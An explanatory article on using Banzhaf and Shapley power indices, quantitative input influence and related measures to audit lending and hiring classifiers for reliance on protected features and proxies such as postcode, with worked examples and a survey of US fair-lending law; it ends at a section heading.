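# Banzhaf and Shapley scores for auditing a classifier's use of protected and proxy features

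## Voting power and its use on classifiers

The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the outcome depends on what several parties do. Political scientists use them to measure each committee member's power over the outcome of votes. Computer scientists also apply them to classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The classifier's inputs take the place of the committee members, and each input gets a score for how much the decisions depend on it. An auditor can use these scores to assess how much loan decisions depend on race, or on something that stands in for race.

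Suppose a lender's model takes three inputs, or features: the applicant's income, time in their current job, and postcode. Where people of different races mostly live in different districts, the postcode carries information about race, and a model trained on past lending decisions may have learned a rule about postcodes that works much like a rule about race. A *protected feature* is an input that records a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions may not lawfully or fairly rest. A *proxy feature* is an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected characteristic. This lender's model has no protected features, but the postcode is a proxy feature for race.

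The law largely determines which characteristics are protected. In American credit law they include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary of the rules. Under the 2026 official commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, neutral criteria are prohibited only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them with the intention of favouring or harming people on those grounds. A score for a classifier's reliance on postcode is relevant to whether postcode functions as a proxy, but it is not evidence of intention.

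Lenders now use language models, and *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits how such models judge real American mortgage applications. The researchers kept the applicant's finances the same and changed the neighbourhood description to place the home in either a mostly White or a mostly minority census tract. Race never appeared in the prompt. Power indices use the same kind of comparison, with and without one feature, but repeat it across every combination of the other features, because a postcode that makes no difference to a rich applicant may decide the outcome for a poorer one.

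### Where the two indices come from

People noticed long ago that votes differ from power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, complained that the large states' blocs of votes would give them more than their proportionate power. In *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) write that Martin was right in principle, but they calculate that the thirteen states' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their votes.

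The earliest known scientific treatment of voting power is a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist. Penrose measured a member's power by how far the member's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. This excess is half the chance that the member's vote decides the result. Later theorists overlooked the paper for decades and reinvented much of it.

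The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 "value" concerned games in which players cooperate to earn something and must then divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated it in a form that is easy to calculate with. The players arrive in a random order, each is credited with whatever the group gains on that player's arrival, and the credits are averaged over all the orders. They always add up to what the whole group earns. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to legislatures in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias "unsuspected and unintended" by the people who drew it up, which is much the same worry that auditors have about a trained model.

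In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), the American lawyer John Banzhaf argued that a representative's share of the votes does not measure their voting power. American courts had begun to require that every citizen's vote carry equal worth, and some counties had responded by giving each town's representative votes in proportion to the town's population. Banzhaf's best-known example is the board of Nassau County, New York. On his reading of its rules, six representatives held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest could pass a motion, but one of them with all three of the smallest had at most 14 votes, so the three smallest could never change a result. New York's highest court took up the argument. As Banzhaf (1968) quotes its ruling in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, the test is a legislator's ability "to affect the passage or defeat of a measure",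 not the number of votes cast.

Banzhaf measured a voter's power by counting, among all possible combinations of votes, those in which the voter could change the outcome by switching. He gave every combination equal weight. In 1965 he said he was assuming nothing about how likely any of them was, but, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, that gave him no grounds for weighting them equally. By 1968 he was arguing that, before anything is known about the issues or the parties, all combinations are equally likely and so equally significant.

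### A vote with weights 2, 1 and 1

Suppose a committee has three voters. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. A *coalition* is any set of voters in favour, including the empty set and the whole committee. Its *coalition value* is 1 if the motion passes with exactly those voters in favour and 0 otherwise. A voter's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in that value when the voter joins. A voter is *pivotal* for a coalition if joining or leaving it changes the result.

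| In favour | Votes | Result | Pivotal voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | fails | none |
| A | 2 | fails | B, C |
| B | 1 | fails | A |
| C | 1 | fails | A |
| A, B | 3 | passes | A, B |
| A, C | 3 | passes | A, C |
| B, C | 2 | fails | A |
| A, B, C | 4 | passes | A |

A is pivotal in six of the eight coalitions, and B and C in two each, so their Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. B has half of A's votes but only a third of A's power. The indices add up to 5/4 because more than one voter can be pivotal in the same coalition. For example, when A and B are in favour and C is against, either A or B could defeat the motion by switching sides, so both count as pivotal.

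Penrose's version gives the same answer. If all eight coalitions are equally likely, A is on the winning side in seven, losing only when A alone is in favour. That probability, 7/8, exceeds 1/2 by 3/8, which is half of 3/4.

Shapley and Shubik's method adds up the voters' support one voter at a time and identifies the voter who brings the total to three.

| Order of arrival | Running total | Voter who completes the majority |
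|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A completes the majority in four of the six orders, B in one and C in one, which gives Shapley-Shubik indices of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The indices always add up to 1 because exactly one voter completes the majority in each order.

The two methods agree on which coalitions A can swing but weight them differently. When A arrives, nobody, B alone, C alone, or both may already be in favour. Banzhaf's method gives each case a weight of 1/4. Shapley's method, which counts orders of arrival, gives 1/3 to nobody, 1/3 to both, and 1/6 each to B alone and C alone, because it weights every coalition size equally and divides that weight evenly among the coalitions of that size. A is pivotal in every case except the first, so its score is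 3/4 by Banzhaf's method and 2/3 by Shapley's.

Shapley's 1967 paper describes the same game as a market. One player owns a right-hand glove, two others own a left-hand glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the right-hand glove corresponds to A, since no sale is possible without that player and one partner is enough. Shapley's table gives that player 66.7 cents and the other two 16.7 cents each. The shares add up to a dollar because the players divide the proceeds of the sale, whereas a vote on a new road has no such sum to divide. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the field spent decades confusing two notions of power, influence over what happens and an expected share in a prize. They argue that Banzhaf's count measures influence, while Shapley and Shubik's began as a measure of shares.

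Many users of the Banzhaf index have divided each figure by the total so that the figures sum to 1, which here would give 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Pradeep Dubey and Shapley called this step "not as innocent as it seems" in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, and Felsenthal and Machover give a small example of how it can mislead. Three voters with one vote each must all agree for a motion to pass, and a fourth member has no vote. Each of the three can change the result in 1/4 of the cases. If the fourth member gains a vote and a motion still needs three votes, the original voters become more powerful, at 3/8 each, but their share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Anyone comparing two versions of a lending model by such shares could similarly report that reliance on the postcode had fallen when it had risen.

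### From voters to features

Suppose the lender's model is a points score. A high income earns two points, a postcode on the lender's favoured list earns one, and two years in the same job earn one. The model approves anyone with three points or more. This is the same rule as the committee's, with income as A, postcode as B and time in the job as C. The postcode is pivotal in a quarter of the combinations, when the applicant has a high income and less than two years in the job.

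*Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices* (Kulynych and Troncoso, 2017) sets out this correspondence. Features are the players, an applicant's list of yes-or-no features is a coalition, and the classification is the result of the vote. Power becomes *reliance*, the extent to which the model's decisions depend on a feature. A feature's *pivotality* is the share of equally likely coalitions in which it is pivotal, counting flips in either direction. In other work, the coalition value can be any number. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), it is typically the model's prediction when the features outside the coalition are hidden or averaged out. A later section covers how to hide them. A feature's *Banzhaf value* is the average of its marginal contributions, with their plus or minus signs, over all coalitions weighted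 equally. Its *Shapley value* is the average when every coalition size is equally likely, as is every coalition within a size.

The choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values can change what an auditor reports. Suppose the lender raises the pass mark from three points to four, so that an applicant needs all three advantages. The postcode still earns one point and still decides the outcome in one of the four combinations of the other two features, which is now high income with a long time in the job. Its Banzhaf value stays at 1/4, but its Shapley value doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, because this combination is the only one of its size and so receives all of that size's weight. Income's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The model now relies more on the postcode as a share of everything that drives its decisions, even though the postcode matters in the same number of combinations as before.

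In practice, the Shapley value is mostly preferred to the Banzhaf value. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, list ten earlier works that use game theory to interpret machine-learning models, and nine of them use the Shapley value. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. One attraction is that when a lender has to explain a single applicant's score, the features' Shapley values sum to the gap between that score and the average one. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values generally do not sum to this gap, but that the two methods often rank features similarly.

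The exception among the ten is *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015), which addresses a concern close to the auditor's. Its motivating examples are credit scores that depend on age and address, and online shops that offer different discounts based on where the customer lives. Its measure counts how often changing one feature changes the classification. When Datta and colleagues tried the measure on Google's advertisements, the strongest influence they found for any feature was on a Spanish-language advertisement, which is roughly the result one would hope for if the measure works.

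### Where the analogy strains

Voters can in principle vote in any combination, but features such as income, postcode and time in a job tend to go together, so some of the combinations that Banzhaf's count treats as equal may describe hardly any real applicants. The assumption is poor even for elections. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* reports that results from American and European elections contradicted the random voting behind the indices. Banzhaf's reply to this kind of objection was that he wanted to measure the power built into the rules, whatever people then did with it. An auditor can make the same argument about a model, whose rule about postcodes exists whether or not anyone has yet triggered it, but a regulator who asks how many people the rule has hurt will need the real distribution of applicants.

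Kulynych and Troncoso found this gap when they scored a small neural network they had trained on 187 of 267 heart scans, each described by 22 yes-or-no features. They computed the Banzhaf index once over every possible combination of features and once over the 267 actual scans. Several features scored high on all their measures, but the index for the actual scans also gave high scores to features that the other methods had rated low. The Shapley value has this problem too. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), lists sensitivity to correlated features among its known weaknesses. Davila-Pena and colleagues respond by grouping dependent features and extending Banzhaf's count to the groups, much as voting theorists treat parties.

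A voter has only two choices, for or against, but a feature such as postcode can take thousands of values. Kulynych and Troncoso convert such a feature into many yes-or-no features, one for each value, but this allows impossible combinations in which an applicant has two postcodes. Datta and colleagues let a feature keep all its values and compare only cases found in the data. Their count equals Banzhaf's when every feature has two values and the data contain every combination. Real data seldom contain every combination, and if no one else in the data differs from an applicant only in postcode, that applicant adds nothing to the postcode's score, however much the model relies on it.

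Features also differ from votes in that the same feature can help one applicant and harm another, while an extra vote in favour never defeats a motion in an ordinary committee. Suppose the lender runs a scheme for low earners in certain districts, and its model approves low earners only inside those districts and high earners only outside them. Moving an applicant across the boundary always flips the decision, so the postcode's pivotality is 1. But moving into one of the districts turns a refusal into an approval for a low earner and an approval into a refusal for a high earner. These opposite effects cancel, so the postcode's Banzhaf and Shapley values are both zero.

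## Deciding what the audit should detect

An auditor who suspects that a lender's model relies on race may want to know whether it uses race itself, whether it uses a proxy for race, or which inputs make approval rates differ between racial groups. These questions can have different answers for the same model, and each requires a different measurement, so the auditor has to decide which question to ask before choosing between Banzhaf and Shapley values.

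Suppose that half of the lender's applicants are White and half belong to a minority, and that 80% of the White applicants but only 20% of the minority applicants live in favoured postcodes. In both groups, half have a high income and half have spent two years in the same job, independently of each other and of every other feature. The lender's original rule approves applicants who have a high income and at least one of the other two advantages, so it approves 45% of the White applicants and 30% of the minority applicants. The *group disparity*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, is 15 percentage points. The rule does not use race directly, and its use of postcode accounts for the whole disparity.

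### Replacing one input at random

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a measure of influence that an auditor can adapt to several questions. The auditor picks a *quantity of interest*, such as the share of women whom a company hires. The auditor then replaces one input, for every person, with a value drawn at random from the population, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model again and records the change. The Quantitative Input Influence (QII) of input *i* is

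ι(*i*) = *Q*(*X*) − *Q*(*X*₋ᵢ*U*ᵢ)

where *Q* is the quantity of interest, *X* stands for people's real inputs, and *X*₋ᵢ*U*ᵢ stands for the same inputs with the random draw *U*ᵢ in place of input *i*.

Replacing an input with a random value, drawn independently of everything else about the person, breaks the link between that input and the ones that usually go with it. The paper's example is a moving company whose hiring model receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights. Men can lift more on average, so both inputs are correlated with being hired, and an analyst can't determine from a correlation between sex and hiring which input the model uses. The model accepts 20% of the women. When the analyst gives every woman a random value for sex, the number accepted stays the same. When the analyst instead gives every woman a random lifting ability, the number rises by 20%.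 The model therefore selects on lifting ability rather than sex, and an American employer might be able to defend that as a business necessity.

The choice of quantity determines what the score measures. For a single applicant, the quantity can be the decision that the applicant received, and the QII is then the chance that a random draw changes that decision. Averaged over all applicants, this is the probability that the input is pivotal when the other inputs keep their real values. For a group, the quantity is the group's approval rate, as with the moving company. For disparity, it is the absolute difference between two groups' approval rates. A rule of thumb in American employment law instead uses a ratio, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. Datta, Sen and Zick prefer the difference because the ratio is unstable when a model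 accepts few people.

For the lender's model, two of these versions work out as follows.

| Input replaced at random | Decisions that change | Disparity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 37.5% | 15 points |
| Postcode | 12.5% | none |
| Time in the job | 12.5% | 15 points |
| Race (not an input) | none | 15 points |

Postcode and time in the job have the same influence on decisions, but only postcode produces disparity. Income affects three times as many decisions as either of them but contributes nothing to the disparity.

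To test for direct use, the auditor should count changed decisions rather than measure changes in a group's approval rate. Opposite effects can cancel out in that rate, as they did in the lender's scheme for low earners.

Replacing one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either input alone makes no difference, although changing both would. In the census data that Datta, Sen and Zick used, more than half of 19,537 people had no single input that could change their classification. They therefore also replace sets of inputs together and average the results, and they prefer the Shapley value as the average.

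### Why removing the protected input is not enough

The same paper includes a test that separates direct use from everything else. The researchers used the "adult" census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and a survey of young Americans to predict arrests. On each dataset, they trained four kinds of classifier, once with sex as an input and once without.

For logistic regression on the adult data, removing sex as a feature barely changed the correlation between sex and the model's decisions, from 0.218 to 0.215, but the measured influence of sex fell from 0.036 to exactly 0. Across all eight pairs of models, the correlation changed by at most 0.013, and it rose for two pairs. The influence of sex always fell to zero, from starting values between 0.012 and 0.149.

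That zero follows from the definition, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex must produce the same output whatever value the auditor substitutes for it. The result rules out direct use of sex, but it doesn't rule out the use of proxies. The remaining correlation must come from the other inputs, and the score for sex doesn't show which of them are responsible or whether the company could justify using them.

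Removing the protected input can even create a proxy. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, work through a case in which loan clerks have been setting interest rates by the rule

rate = base − salary − race

where race takes a positive value for White applicants, who therefore pay less. The clerks ignored the postcode, but it has a correlation of *r* with race. A model trained on their decisions with race as an input learns the clerks' rule and gives the postcode no weight. If the lender removes race and trains again, the model learns

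rate = base − salary − *r* × postcode

with the variables on a common scale. If *r* is 0.6, the postcode takes over six-tenths of the weight that race had. The QII of race in the new model is zero, yet the model charges people more for living in the wrong postcodes, in proportion to how well the postcode predicts race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination* and argue that a fair model should remove the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other input at what it was when race was included. An auditor who can retrain the model could check for this by comparing the postcode's score before and after the lender drops race.

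### Influence that passes through other inputs

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) measure a feature's *indirect influence*, which is its effect on decisions through any other features that carry its information. For sex, they change the other inputs as little as possible to stop those inputs from revealing a person's sex, then run the original model on the altered data. For example, if lifting ability is an input, a woman who is stronger than 70% of women and a man who is stronger than 70% of men would both receive the value midway between their original values. The indirect influence of sex is the resulting loss of accuracy. They also use a second version that measures how many of the model's predictions change.

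They tested the method on 6,000 artificial cases with three interchangeable features. A was the case's number, B was twice that number and C was minus that number. A decision tree trained on these cases used only A. An earlier method, which shuffles a feature's values at random, correctly showed that the tree did not use B or C. With the new method, obscuring any one of the three left the tree doing little better than chance, because obscuring B or C also removes the information in A. On the adult data, shuffling sex left a decision tree's predictions essentially unchanged, but obscuring sex changed 13% of them and obscuring race changed 8%.

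A high score of this kind shows that decisions depend on information connected with sex, but not that the dependence is improper. The moving company's model would get a high score even though its QII for sex is zero, because obscuring sex would remove the difference between men's and women's recorded lifting abilities and change who gets hired. An auditor who objects to every route from sex to hiring will want the high score, while one who accepts the lifting requirement will consider it a false alarm. The method can also miss some proxies because it alters the other inputs one at a time, which, as the researchers acknowledge, is not guaranteed to remove all the information about sex.

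Adler and colleagues criticise QII's treatment of overlapping inputs. In the adult data, "marital status" and "relationship" (household role, such as husband or wife) carry much of the same information, and both are proxies for sex. Yet QII gave relationship less than half the score of marital status, and sex less than half the score of relationship. Their own method, on a different model, gave marital status and relationship almost equal scores. The objection is fair if the auditor wants to know how much information about sex reaches the decision. But if the auditor wants to know which inputs the model uses, and it mostly uses marital status, then unequal scores are correct.

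### Requiring both association and influence

A definition in Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combines the two ideas. A model has *proxy use* of race if some step in its calculations is strongly associated with race and also influences the decision. They explain why both conditions are necessary with four imaginary banks:

- One bank uses race openly.
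- Another uses postcodes that reveal race.
- A third also uses postcodes, but selects a mixture of Black and White areas, so that its test is unrelated to race even though the postcodes themselves are not.
- The last bank selects White areas but hides this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and are unlikely to accept. Its offers show no association with race.

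An auditor who searched for inputs that predict race would wrongly accuse the third bank. Checking for group disparity instead would lead the auditor to clear the last bank, although its decisions still depend on a test that separates Black from White areas.

The paper measures association on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other):

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

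Here *X* is the result of the step and *Z* is the protected characteristic. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty left in *X* once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure considers how well each predicts the other, so that it picks out the part of an input that matches race. A full postcode may predict race very well, but race does not predict a full postcode, so the postcode counts as a strong proxy only if the model reduces it to something close to race. Even a fairly accurate predictor can score low on this scale. For the lender's model, guessing an applicant's race from whether the postcode was favoured would be right 80% of the time, but the association is only 0.16.

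The influence of a step is its QII, the chance that the decision changes when the step's result is replaced with that of another person chosen at random. For the lender's postcode, this is 12.5%. The model has proxy use if the step's association and influence both reach the minimums the auditor has chosen. People still have to judge whether the proxy use is acceptable, because a company may have a good reason for it.

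Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on the adult data without sex. The tree's top test was on relationship, which had a large influence and was significantly associated with sex, since its values include "husband" and "wife". They also studied the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The association between race and the rule's overall result was 0.044, but it was 0.051 and 0.060 in the two branches for different ranks. The differences and the dataset are small, but they illustrate how part of a model can be more strongly associated with a protected feature than the model's final decisions are.

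Looking inside the model is essential to this approach. The researchers list four reasonable requirements for a definition of proxy use:

- A model that is influenced by race itself has proxy use.
- Replacing race with a perfect predictor of race does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all unrelated to race has no proxy use.

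They prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four. When a model computes a stand-in for race from its other inputs, the stand-in's effect can cancel out and leave no trace in the model's behaviour. They instead search the model's code for steps that meet both conditions. The auditor therefore needs the code, and a developer could defeat the search by rewriting the code. The search can also miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination.

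Banzhaf and Shapley scores for individual decisions measure only the influence part of this definition, so an auditor who uses them to look for proxies has to measure association separately. The impossibility result also limits what any score based on a model's inputs and outputs can establish.

### Finding the source of a disparity

Datta, Sen and Zick applied QII to the disparity between men and women in the adult data. Although the model had sex as an input, replacing marital status at random reduced the disparity more (by 0.09) than replacing sex did (by 0.07). Replacing the relationship input increased the disparity by 0.09, and replacing any other input changed it by at most 0.02.

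The paper is inconsistent about the signs of these scores. Its formula subtracts the disparity after an input is replaced from the disparity before, so an input that widens the disparity has a positive score and one that narrows it has a negative score. However, its discussion and charts describe inputs that widen the disparity as having negative influence. Following the formula is simplest. On that convention, marital status scores +0.09, sex +0.07 and relationship −0.09, and drug history scores −0.08 for the disparity between races in predicted arrests. Drug history is correlated with race, but the model's decisions are more equal with it than without it. The absolute value in the formula can hide a reversal. If replacing an input turned a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women, its score would be zero.

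These scores need not add up to the disparity, so an auditor can't use them to say how much of it is due to each input. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) solves this with Shapley values. The value of a coalition is the disparity when only the coalition's features keep their real values. Each person still counts towards their real group, even if the method has replaced the protected feature in the model's input. When every feature is replaced, the decisions are unrelated to the group and the disparity is zero, so the Shapley values add up to the whole disparity. In the lender's case, the postcode's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both the full 15 points, because adding the postcode makes the same difference to every coalition.

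In 2020, Scott Lundberg, a developer of SHAP, a widely used tool for computing Shapley values, suggested a simpler method, which is to compute each person's Shapley values and compare the averages for the two groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a counterexample, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the criticism. For example, a lender's model might use two yes-or-no inputs, each true of a random half of the population. People whose two answers match form the first group, and everyone else forms the second. The model's score is the first input minus the second, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Everyone in the first group scores 0, and the second group divides evenly between 1 and −1. Each input's average Shapley value is the same in both groups, but if the lender approves scores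 of 0 or more, it approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

The problem here comes from explaining the score instead of the decision. If the auditor records each decision as 1 or 0 and computes Shapley values for that, the differences between the groups' average values must add up to the disparity, so they cannot all be zero if there is a disparity. The example also undermines Datta, Sen and Zick's claim that any input with a high QII for disparity is a proxy. Replacing either input at random removes the whole disparity, yet neither input on its own provides any information about the group.

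Even a correct decomposition can show large contributions when there is little or no total disparity. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) describes a model that decides eligibility for health insurance from fitness and income. Age is not an input, but both inputs vary with it, and the model approves 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people. The paper's method, which also scores combinations of features, attributes 0.355 of the 0.53 disparity to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the two together, with a small error. Lowering the income requirement for less fit people almost eliminates the disparity. Fitness still contributes 0.322, but income now contributes −0.388. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss that the model still favours the young on fitness and offsets this on income.

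The result also depends on where the lender sets the pass mark. Raising it from three points to four leaves the disparity at 15 percentage points, with approval rates of 20% and 5%, but the minority rate falls from two-thirds of the White rate to a quarter of it. Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, therefore compute Shapley contributions to the gap at many thresholds. They obtain each coalition's value by training a new model on only those features, which would take over a million models for 20 features. Retraining also measures what the features contribute to models trained on that data, whereas the auditor needs to know what one finished model does with them.

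Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, found that marital status narrowed a gap between men and women in the adult data, whereas Datta, Sen and Zick had found that it widened the gap they measured. The 2026 paper divides a measure of the model's performance between men and women, then divides each group's part among the features. A feature's contribution to the gap is its part for men minus its part for women. The measure was the true positive rate, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the model identifies. The rate for men was about 24 percentage points higher, or 0.482 on the paper's scale, where random guessing scores 1. Age contributed 0.430 to this gap, working hours 0.281, education 0.067 and marital status −0.296.

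The two findings are compatible because they come from different models, with different inputs and definitions of disparity. But they show that it means little to say marital status "drives" a disparity without specifying which one.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values from a family whose members all have *efficiency*, meaning that the features' scores add up to the total being explained. The Banzhaf value is not in this family because it lacks efficiency. One member, the least-squares prenucleolus, adds the same amount to every feature's Banzhaf score so that the scores sum to that total. It gave 0.409 for age, 0.288 for hours, 0.076 for education and −0.292 for marital status. Using the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, would therefore have left the ranking of these four features unchanged.

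### What the law asks

The legal importance of each question is changing, at least in the United States. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, an unjustified difference in outcomes that need not be intentional. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, effective from 21 July (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). For credit cards and car loans, this makes the intentional use of a proxy more important in federal law than the disparity itself. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule does not alter state law (LexBlog, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry,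 *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Two organisations sued over the credit rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In employment, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in a case about a company's high-school diploma requirement, but NCLC notes that a 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to eliminate the doctrine from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no numerical test for a proxy.

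## Setting up the game: what a coalition is and how absent features are filled in

Banzhaf and Shapley scores both average differences between coalition values, so an auditor must first decide what a coalition is and how to obtain its value. Researchers have used the name "Banzhaf" for scores from two different games. In one, a coalition is a complete input to the model, and the score describes the model as a whole. In the other, a coalition is a set of features that keep one applicant's values, and the score describes that applicant's decision.

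### A score for the whole model

In the game that Kulynych and Troncoso set up, a coalition is an applicant's list of yes-or-no features, so the coalition of high income and favoured postcode is someone with those two advantages and less than two years in the job. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ possible applicants, and the pivotality of feature *i* is

(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ |*F*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *F*(*S*)|

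where *S* runs over the coalitions without *i*, and *F* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

"Equally likely coalitions" here means that every conceivable input counts the same. The auditor has to be able to run the model but needs no data about real applicants. A score of zero means that the feature cannot change the decision for any input. It may still change the model's confidence, so if a lender also uses the confidence to set interest rates, the auditor has to examine that separately. Kulynych and Troncoso also see a use for unrealistic inputs when someone is trying to trick the model, since that person need not submit typical data.

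The drawback is that the impossible applicants can far outnumber the possible ones. If the lender records ten districts as ten yes-or-no features, only 10 of the 1,024 combinations place an applicant in exactly one district. Changing one of those features for an applicant with one district either removes that district or adds a second, so it never moves the applicant from one district to another.

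Kulynych and Troncoso also define a version weighted by how common each input is. The empirical version they ran on the heart scans starts from real cases but still changes one feature and runs the model on the result. With the ten districts, every change to a district feature turns a real applicant into someone with either no district or two districts. A score of zero is also weaker evidence in this version that a feature doesn't matter, because the feature might still decide the outcome for a future applicant unlike anyone in the data.

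### Scores from past decisions alone

An auditor who cannot run the model may still have a record of its decisions. The 2015 measure by Datta and colleagues uses only such records:

χᵢ = Σₐ Σ_b |*v*(*a*₋ᵢ, *b*) − *v*(*a*)|

Here *a* is a person in the data, *v* is the decision, and (*a*₋ᵢ, *b*) is another person in the data who has value *b* for feature *i* and matches *a* on every other feature. The measure counts matched pairs who received different decisions. To guarantee matches in their test on Google's advertisements, Datta and colleagues simulated 1,200 users with every combination of two sexes, three age bands and two languages.

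*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) tested the measure on 12,156 pictures of happy and sad faces, treating each of the 2,304 pixels as a feature. Every pixel scored zero because no two pictures differed in only one pixel.

Their alternative scores the features for one person, *x*, by comparing that person with everyone else in the data:

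φ(*x*) = Σ (*y* − *x*) × α(distance between *x* and *y*) × *s*(*x*, *y*)

where *s* is 1 if *x* and *y* received the same decision and −1 if they did not, and α is a weight that the auditor chooses. Suppose the lender refused an applicant and the auditor suspects age. Each older applicant whom the lender also refused raises the score for age, and each older applicant whom it approved lowers it. Sliwinski and colleagues prove that only measures of this form meet six conditions, one of which is that features should score zero on average when the decisions are random. The method needs features with a natural order, such as age, or with only two values. It does not suit ethnicity or postcode when these have many categories.

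Like the 2015 measure, this one reduces to a multiple of the Banzhaf value when the data contain every coalition. With real data, the two can differ on whether a model uses a feature at all. For example, suppose a model receives a proxy feature P and a protected feature Z, each either 0 or 1, and outputs P. Out of every 100 people, 45 have both features at 1, 45 have both at 0, 5 have only P at 1, and 5 have only Z at 1.

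For a person with both features at 1, the weight that Sliwinski and colleagues chose for the faces, one divided by the squared distance, gives P a score of 27.5 and Z a score of 17.5, although the model ignores Z. The measure by Datta and colleagues gives Z a score of zero, because people who differ only in Z always receive the same decision. Comparing such matched pairs can separate a feature's use from its correlation with other features. A measure that doesn't use matched pairs also gives credit to features that are only correlated with the real cause. An auditor who can run the model can avoid this trade-off by creating the matched pairs that the data lacks.

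### A score for one decision

In the second game, the auditor starts with one applicant and chooses which of that applicant's feature values to keep. For the coalition of income and postcode, the auditor now keeps the real values of those two features and fills in the rest by some rule. The coalition's value is the model's average output on the resulting inputs. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) computes Banzhaf values in this game as signed averages.

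"Equally likely coalitions" now refers to the sets of features that the auditor keeps. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 such sets, and Banzhaf's method gives each the same weight, whether a feature has two possible values or thousands. Any assumption about which applicants are common comes from the *replacement rule*, the way the auditor fills in absent features, and not from this equal weighting.

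The two games are the same when the applicant answers yes to everything and the auditor replaces every absent value with no, because keeping a set of features then produces the input with yes for those features and no for the others. For any other applicant or replacement rule, Banzhaf scores from the two games are not comparable.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining models differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results. Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in how they summarise the results. The paper lists more than a dozen ways of removing features, several specific to images, but four cover most of what an auditor of applicants' records would consider.

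### Four replacement rules

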